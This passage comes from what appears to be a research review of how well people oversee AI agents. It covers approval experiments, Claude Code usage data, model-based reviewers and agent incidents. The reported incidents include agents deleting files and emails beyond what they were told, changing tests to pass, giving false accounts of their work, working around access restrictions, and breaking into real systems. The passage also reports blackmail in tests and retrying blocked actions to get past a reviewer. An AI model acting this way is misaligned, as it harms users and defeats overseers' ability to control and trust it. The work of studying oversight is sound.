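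However, participants reported noticing a manipulative design in 34% of tasks when they watched the agent and 41% when they worked alone. That difference is small enough to be chance, but their comments also suggest that they noticed less when watching. Several had looked only at the item or page that the agent chose, and one said they "did not even see" the other products. Participants did well partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they had not noticed the manipulative design. A hit rate counts such cases as successes. Participants also lost nothing by stopping the agent, whereas someone who needed the purchase might have let it continue.

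*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between confidence and detection. Three-quarters of its 303 participants felt able to spot problems with AI, but participants noticed a misbehaving agent only 9% to 25% of the time, depending on the type of warning they saw.

In Yan's experiment, too, participants reported a high sense of control under all three permission designs, with no reliable difference between them, although one design let through far more overreach. A company therefore can't judge how good its overseers are by asking them. Their approval records aren't enough to judge them by either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, without trusting it any more.

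### Comparing the results

The table compares the main results. In each case, the overseer reviewed an action or a finished piece of work and decided whether to accept it.

| Study and condition | Share of cases that were bad | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, standing rules | 39% | 40% | Few |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 33% | 39% | Not reported |
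| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, usual log | 50% | 54% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | 50% | 54% | 0% |

Participants in these experiments did poorly even though they had little else to do, so giving an agent's overseer fewer other duties might help less than the flight-simulation experiments suggest. A person reviewing an agent's code or its request to send a file first has to work out what could be wrong. Programming skill and fuller displays were both associated with better detection, which suggests that knowledge and information matter as well as attention.

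Real agents should produce far fewer bad actions than these, so at the same rates an overseer would block many more good requests than bad ones. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are bad. At the rates for the consequences display, the overseer would catch about 8 of the bad requests but also block about 140 good ones, which few owners would accept. If the overseer became lenient enough to block only 2% of good requests, a d' of 1.77 implies that they would catch about 39% of the bad ones. With the short description, they would catch about 21%. The true figures could be lower, because people search less carefully when they seldom find anything.

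Low stakes may have biased the results in the opposite direction. Nobody lost money or data by approving a bad action in these simulations. A programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in serious work. People might well do so, but none of these experiments raised the stakes while keeping the failure rate the same, so they can't show whether people check more when the stakes are higher.

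The agents in these experiments also could not respond to a refusal by trying something else, as a real agent can. Yan's assistant followed a script whatever the participant decided, and Tang's participants watched recordings. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set.

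### Discretion, and oversight over time

Yan's experiment comes closest to testing the effect of discretion, because its three permission designs differed in how much the assistant could do without asking. It could take none of the 18 actions on its own under per-action approval and eight under model review. Under standing rules, it could take the five uncategorised actions and any others the participant had allowed. The extra freedom did little direct harm, since only 15 overreach actions ran without a prompt. But the script was the same for every participant, so an assistant with more freedom could not try anything new. The other experiments changed the display, the quality of the agent's work or the person's role. None compared agents that could choose how much to risk or what to aim for with agents that could not.

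No published study seems to vary an agent's discretion and measure how well people detect its bad actions over time. Most sessions in these experiments lasted an hour or less, and Yan's averaged about 11 minutes. Bad actions were also common throughout, so participants never saw the long run of good work that made people miss failures in the older experiments.

The closest thing to a long-term study measures approvals rather than detection. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months,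 so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think that habit under a growing workload explains this best. They reason that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. That argument is weak, because good code also leaves less to comment on, and the agents received updates during the period. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, which fits habit better than a general improvement in the agents, but it also fits reviewers learning which changes they could safely accept. The researchers could not tell these two explanations apart because they had no measure of how many approved changes were faulty.

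Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI gradually erodes the attention, judgement and practical skill that oversight requires. This extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, and the older evidence on monitoring and takeover makes it plausible. But the paper is a review with no new measurements of people overseeing agents.

In the one experiment here that compared earlier and later detection, the programmers improved, but they had seen which of their first solutions had failed. The owner of a real agent may not learn for months, or ever, that a bad action got through, and so has much less opportunity to improve this way.

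## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

Most experiments on overseeing AI agents last an hour or less, and the researchers know in advance which actions are bad. Companies that run agents have records of what people do over months of real work. These usage records show how much people leave to an agent and how often they step in, but rarely whether the agent's work was right. Incident reports describe failures that somebody found, but not how often similar work went well.

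### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also classified them as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

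On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of a user's instruction and Claude's work on it. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

The planning and execution categories match goal discretion and execution discretion only loosely. Planning includes deciding what counts as done, which is a matter of goals, but also choosing an approach, which is usually part of carrying out a given task. Claude's 30% share of planning decisions therefore doesn't measure how often it set its own goals. The classification also doesn't account for stakes, so renaming a variable and deleting a database could each count as one execution decision.

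The classifier also records who made a decision without recording whether they had the right to make it. If a user asks Claude to repair a login page and Claude decides to replace the whole password system, the classifier would attribute a planning decision to Claude whether or not the user wanted this. The figures therefore mix overreach with discretion that people granted.

People may leave the planning to Claude on jobs that need more steps anyway, so the difference between 16 and eight actions doesn't show that discretion over planning makes an agent run for longer. The number of actions per instruction also rose with the user's expertise, from about five for novices at the task to 12 for experts. This relationship remained after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value and the user's occupation.

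Experts also got better results. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Long runs could therefore look safer than short ones only because the people who start them know more.

The classifier's labels for who made a decision are hard to check because no automatic record shows this. Its labels for whether a session changed any code agreed with automatic records more than 90% of the time. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but both models could make the same mistake. It doubts that human labels would be a reliable standard, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to judge. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of use, so people probably make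 a smaller share of decisions across all of Claude Code than these figures suggest.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. By default, the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn off this requirement and can interrupt the agent while it works.

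| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which cites approval fatigue as a reason to have another model review the actions instead.

Anthropic interprets the change with experience as a shift in strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Their reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests they were following the work. But another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without checking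 whether the work was correct.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. The share of sessions without approvals more than doubled, while interruptions rose by only four percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized the small rise in interruptions, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise in interruptions may also reflect longer turns, which give users more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contain 1.8 times as many actions as new users' turns, experienced users interrupt no more often per action. A difference of that size is plausible because experts' instructions led to 2.4 times as many actions as novices' did, although that comparison is based on knowledge of the task rather than experience with the tool.

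The comparison may also partly reflect differences between users. It covers only users who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. Some users may also have disliked the approval requests all along and only later learned how to turn them off.

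Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. The customer data on experience includes no measure of success.

### Why the logs cannot settle it

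Suppose an experienced user interrupts an agent in 90 of 1,000 turns, each time because of a serious error. The log of interruptions is the same whether the agent made serious errors in 100 turns or, because the user now gives it harder work, in 300. The user caught 90% of the errors in the first case but only 30% in the second.

The 93% acceptance rate has the same problem. Three very different overseers could produce it:

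| Overseer | Bad requests, as a share of all requests | Requests accepted | Bad requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Performs like the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment | 2% | 93% | 40% |
| Refuses 7% of requests at random | Any share | 93% | 93% |

To tell them apart, someone would have to find out which requests were bad, for example by carefully rechecking a random sample of those that users had accepted. Anthropic has published no such check of its customers' approvals. Its engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised, in order to test an automatic reviewer. They found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the collection can't show how many such actions nobody noticed.

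Studies that ask people about their habits support both interpretations. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners tended to supervise an agent less closely as they grew more confident in it, and one often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which tested a tool that displays each step of a coding agent's work, found that participants did not watch the steps continuously and often looked for the answer to a specific question. That could be an efficient way to supervise, but only if people know which questions to ask.

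*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. It also offers a hypothesis for later research that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it review its approval requests less closely. If so, one form of supervision partly replaces the other, and more interruptions would not mean more supervision overall.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports at least one interruption in about 7% of chats that use its automatic review mode. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 9% because Cursor counts chats in which the tool stops to involve the user, while Anthropic counts turns in which the user stops the agent. A low rate in Cursor's data shows that the tool rarely interrupts people, but does not measure how closely they watch it.

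### Supervision outside programming

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, but only 67% of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

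In the sample, 80% of actions came from agents with some apparent safeguard. Only 0.8% seemed impossible to undo, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Each action appears without the ones before and after it, so an agent that sends one harmless message would look the same as one that sends it 5,000 times.

Agents also hand some decisions back to people. On the most complex tasks in Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions leave users with fewer errors to catch if Claude asks them at the right moments, but an agent won't ask about a misunderstanding it hasn't detected.

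### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to computer files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its labels.

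Among the reports of harm or attacks that contained the relevant information, users noticed the problem at once in 83% of cases and later in 10%. In 8%, the user never noticed, and security researchers reported the problem. The damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases.

The 83% is not a detection rate, because people can report only what somebody has noticed, and an empty folder is easier to notice than a subtle change to a file or a stolen password. In 68% of cases where the agents' reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% they gave a false account, such as invented test results.

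Users had let the agent act without asking for approval in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Between 20% and 40% of Claude Code sessions also run that way, though the comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and some describe weaknesses rather than accidents. We can't tell from the 28% whether skipping approvals is dangerous without knowing how common the setting is among people who had no trouble.

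In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the approval request did not show the user what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine even if the script contains harmful code. Hossain and colleagues reproduced this problem in their experiment on approval displays.

The reports also show that agents with only execution discretion can fail in ways that look like a misuse of goal discretion. In 76 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent had pursued the wrong goal. Some agents had to repair a program that was failing its tests and changed the tests instead, though they had no permission to redefine success. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. For example, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Wider discretion may make such failures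 more common, but they also occur without it.

Checking the record of an agent's work could uncover some of these errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs from research tests of teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, and in most of these cases no agent acted on it. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. The runs were tests rather than deployments, and because all of them had failed, the study can't show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs. But if deployed agents leave similar traces, the 80% of developers who keep no log or audit are missing a chance to find errors early.

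### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted more than 200 emails. She saw this happening but could not stop it from her phone, and had to rush to the computer it was running on. Yan opens the paper on permission policies with this case.

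Yue's instruction gave the agent no discretion to delete anything, but its access to the account let it delete anything in it. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to "compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses older material when a session gets long. In this case the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent had lost an instruction this way.

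This explanation also shows why weeks of good results on the test inbox were poor evidence. A bigger inbox produces more text, which makes compaction more likely, so the fault may never have appeared in testing.

Accounts differ on how much email Summer Yue lost to an OpenClaw agent. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it attempted to delete them. The main evidence is Yue's posts.

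### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
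- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These are failures of execution discretion, since Claude kept to its assigned task but used methods nobody had authorised.

The false police tip differs because the agent could choose its own task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it when Anthropic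 told them on October 7, 81 days later.

Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to an agent misusing goal discretion. Claude's choice of task caused the problem, and a reviewer who checked only whether Claude had completed the form correctly would have found nothing wrong. But Claude could also submit a live form without approval. Tighter limits on either the tasks Claude could choose or the forms it could submit could have prevented the tip.

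Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also removed web access, which had made the cases possible, from all its internal tests.

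### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The long delay before anyone knew about the police tip was not unusual. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real companies' systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It had wide discretion over how to attack its simulated targets but no permission to attack anyone else.

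Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 session records, which found three break-ins. The scan missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. They included a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and gone unidentified for about seven months.

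The company then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is moderately reassuring, because a search that misses half of such incidents would have only about a 6% chance of finding all four. But the staff knew what those four looked like when they designed the search, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

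The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between about 11% and 35%.

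That figure applies to one kind of task, on a model running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The model's goal was fixed, so the result also adds to the evidence that agents overreach even when they have no discretion over their goals. The Institute did not run the same challenge with narrower permissions, so the result doesn't show how much the open internet access contributed.

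### The 2018 Uber crash

An older accident shows a different failure of supervision. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car made the driving decisions on a set route, while a safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The operator was looking at a phone and looked up too late. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failure to guard against operator complacency as a contributing factor.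 A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

An overseer needs to notice a problem and have the means to stop it in time. The operator could have stopped the car at any moment but was not watching, while Yue was watching her inbox but could not stop the agent from her phone. In the police tip case, nobody seems to have been watching when the agent submitted the form. Records that count only approvals and interruptions are not enough to tell whether an overseer was watching or could have stopped the agent in time.

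The crash also shows how much an outside investigation can add. The operator's behaviour is known in detail because a camera inside the car recorded it and an independent agency examined the footage. Records of AI agents usually show what the agent did and which buttons the user pressed, but not what the user was looking at.

### Trading with real money and running a shop

Some deployed agents choose how much to stake. In one group of actions in Anthropic's sample, agents traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own. Claude rated the trades 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, so the sample contains no record of gains or losses.

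In Alpha Arena, a public contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks. They chose what to trade, how much to stake and how much to borrow. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 63%.

These losses are larger than those of the strongest models in the football betting benchmark, but they can't be attributed to the models' freedom to choose their stakes. All six models had the same freedom, and the contest had no fixed-stake versions for comparison. Each model also had only one run, in a volatile market where borrowing magnified gains and losses. The contest shows only that models with this freedom can lose a lot of money quickly.

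In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and the prices and was supposed to make a profit. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest drop came after Claude bought a large number of metal cubes, which it then sold for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to customers who asked for them. When one customer pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers were Anthropic employees entitled to the discount, Claude said it would stop offering discounts, but it started again within days.

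The cubes show how stake discretion can turn poor judgement into a larger loss, because a limit on order size would have contained it. The discounts would have needed a different safeguard, since each one was small. Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and its results improved. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell which of them helped. Wang and colleagues cite similar problems in a test with simulated shops, where every model had some runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

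### Who reports failures

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies whose products failed. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026) points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish details of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI also chose to let outside researchers examine information about the attack. In September 2026, it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. But the company has said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

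Without a common standard, the number of reported incidents is a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it kept looking after publishing the first three. A developer that searched less would have reported fewer incidents and appeared safer. Developers also have an interest in how people read their usage data. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, uses its own figures to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The argument may be right, since frequent approvals seem to wear people out, but the figures don't include how many bad actions users let through.

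## Tests of ways to limit discretion or restore attention

Better training, or prompts that make overseers stop and think, might help them catch more of an agent's mistakes. The agent's owner can also rely less on overseers' attention by having software review some of the agent's actions or by narrowing what the agent may do. Researchers have tested training and changes to the overseer's task for decades, mostly on people supervising simple machines. The evidence on software reviewers and narrower permissions is more recent, and there is less of it.

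### Handing the task back for a while

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a similar idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). People worked for three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation like the one in the 1992 experiment, while a computer monitored the engine gauges. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. Members of another group did so only if they had detected too few of the computer's failures. The control groups left the gauges to the computer throughout.

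Every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with automation. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward.

The exercise took about a ninth of the working time. The experiment ended roughly 40 minutes after the computer resumed monitoring, so it doesn't show how often people would need to repeat the exercise. It also doesn't show whether the benefit came from practice at spotting faults or whether any change of activity would have helped as much. The remedy also requires a person who can do the job. The owner of a trading account could place their own orders one day a month, but someone who uses an agent to write code they don't understand couldn't take over the coding.

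### Training on failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied whether people monitor an automated aid better if it has already failed during their training. The researchers had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of the students, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

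In the test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed one. 80% of the students who had only received the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooked it, so the warned students seem to have learned as much from one real failure as the others had from their training.

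The training did not make students less likely to follow a false diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern, in which students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely while the aid was silent.

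*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion fits the false diagnosis but is a little too strong for the missed alarms, where training prevented most of the errors at the first failure. Failure training is inexpensive, and an owner could use it to practise spotting oversized orders or purchases of the wrong share. It is less promising for an agent with goal discretion, because the trainer has to know in advance what kind of failure to show.

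### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output while overseers are working. If an overseer misses one, they would treat it as a sign that the overseer needs a break, a change of task or more training.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a week, of which one is bad. Adding 20 fake bad requests would increase the overseer's work by 2% and raise the share of bad requests from one in 1,000 to about one in 50. Because people miss a larger share of rare targets, this might help the overseer catch the real one. It would also provide an estimate of the overseer's hit rate, which approval logs lack. The estimate would be rough at first. If the overseer caught 12 of the 20, the measured hit rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

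*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used planted errors to measure how well people review a paper when they know they are looking for errors. Machine-learning experts had up to an hour to find 36 errors inserted into a paper that an AI agent had written, with or without help from an auditing agent. The study didn't test whether occasional planted errors keep people alert through months of routine approvals. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because both the training experiment and the baggage-screening results suggest that people who are alert to familiar failures can still miss unfamiliar ones.

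Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and rotating people between tasks or between work with and without AI. The older vigilance experiments support the breaks, since Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour off. With rotation, a new reviewer may not know what the agent did ten steps earlier and would need time to catch up. Those experiments could not show this problem, because observers could watch a clock pointer without knowing what it had done before their shift.

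### Prompts that make people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before accepting a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or answer on their own first.

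| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed (1–5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost by seeing its advice. People who went through these steps were still much less accurate than those without AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, the share who followed the wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

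The forcing steps may also have made people reject good advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on questions where the AI was wrong probably came with a loss on the others. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have fallen at all. Any such fall would matter more with a better AI, which is right more often. If an agent is wrong once in 100 times, a forcing step at every approval would be worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents would do far more harm than blocking good actions does.

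Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to overseeing an agent. In writing tasks, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought the what-if questions were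 more helpful, and doing both seemed to bring no extra benefit.

One way to check goal discretion is to ask an agent about its assumptions. An owner who tells an agent to make the account grow might learn from its plan that it considers a 40% loss acceptable along the way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a web-agent display that listed the agent's assumptions, but it did not help people catch more wrong answers. One possible reason is that their participants could skim the list, whereas those in the writing experiment had to answer questions about assumptions.

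Forcing steps may also stop working as people get used to them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past them. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes, which is too short to show this.

### Letting a model approve actions

Anthropic offers an "auto mode" for Claude Code in which a second language model replaces many human approvals. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without review, and the second model judges most other actions. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders the flagged actions.

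| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces the number of blocked ordinary actions from about 850 to 40, but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through.

The 17% is only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%, whereas the false alarm rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5% for work like that of Anthropic's staff. The 52 actions could also make the model look better than it is, because they leave out overreach that nobody noticed and because Anthropic's engineers used them to adjust the fast check and choose between designs.

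Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on who would otherwise review the actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are bad:

| Reviewer | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Anthropic's model | About 2 | 4 |
| A person who performs like those who approved every action in Yan's experiment | 4 | 58 |
| A very careful person who misses 5% and wrongly blocks 1% | Fewer than 1 | 10 |

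The last row is hypothetical, and Yan's participants reviewed different actions, so the table is only a rough guide. Anthropic similarly says auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had turned off approvals, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but misread something the user said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. This suggests that a model reviewer could do worse when the user grants more discretion, because a vague goal can be read as authorising more actions. Anthropic's figures don't separate vague requests from precise ones.

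A blocked agent can also try another way of doing the same forbidden thing. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, an agent that made up to three attempts would get one through 43% of the time. Auto mode limits such attempts by handing control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, it ends the session.

### Limits on what the agent may do

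An agent with a $500 spending limit can't spend more than that, whether or not anyone is watching, and no experiment is needed to show this. The open questions are how much useful work the limit prevents and whether the agent can get around it.

| Limit | Support for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes fixed in advance | Models went bankrupt less often in simulated gambling | The agent can't adjust the stake to the opportunity |
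| A cap on each stake | Delegation theory, and gambling tests in which lower caps reduced bankruptcies without ending them | The cap blocks some good large actions |
| A limit on total spending or losses | Arithmetic | The agent may have to stop during a temporary loss |
| Bounded tasks and tools | Security reasoning and practice in deployed agents | Someone must extend the permissions for each new kind of work |
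| Reversible actions | Expected-cost reasoning and practice in deployed agents | Many actions can't be undone, and someone has to notice the mistake |

The gambling tests did not use current models or real money.

Where the owner puts a limit matters as much as what it restricts. Instructions alone did not stop an agent from deleting Summer Yue's emails, and they reduced but did not eliminate blackmail in Anthropic's tests. A limit in the payment system or the account's permissions doesn't depend on the agent remembering or obeying it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also recommends enforcing limits on an agent's access outside the language model.

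Even these limits can fail if they are too loose. Many Claude Code users had set rules that allowed the agent to run any command without approval. Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the model reviewer. A tighter alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. Work that needs access to the network or the host computer also breaks the isolation.

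Being able to undo actions reduces the loss from a bad one, so there is less need to check in advance. Suppose an error costs $1,000 if left in place but only $20 to undo, and the owner notices 90% of errors in time to undo them. The average loss per error falls from $1,000 to $118. If 1% of actions are bad and a check catches 80% of them, checking each action beforehand saves an average of $8.00 per action without the undo option and $0.94 with it. If each check takes $2 worth of the owner's time, checking is worthwhile only without the undo option.

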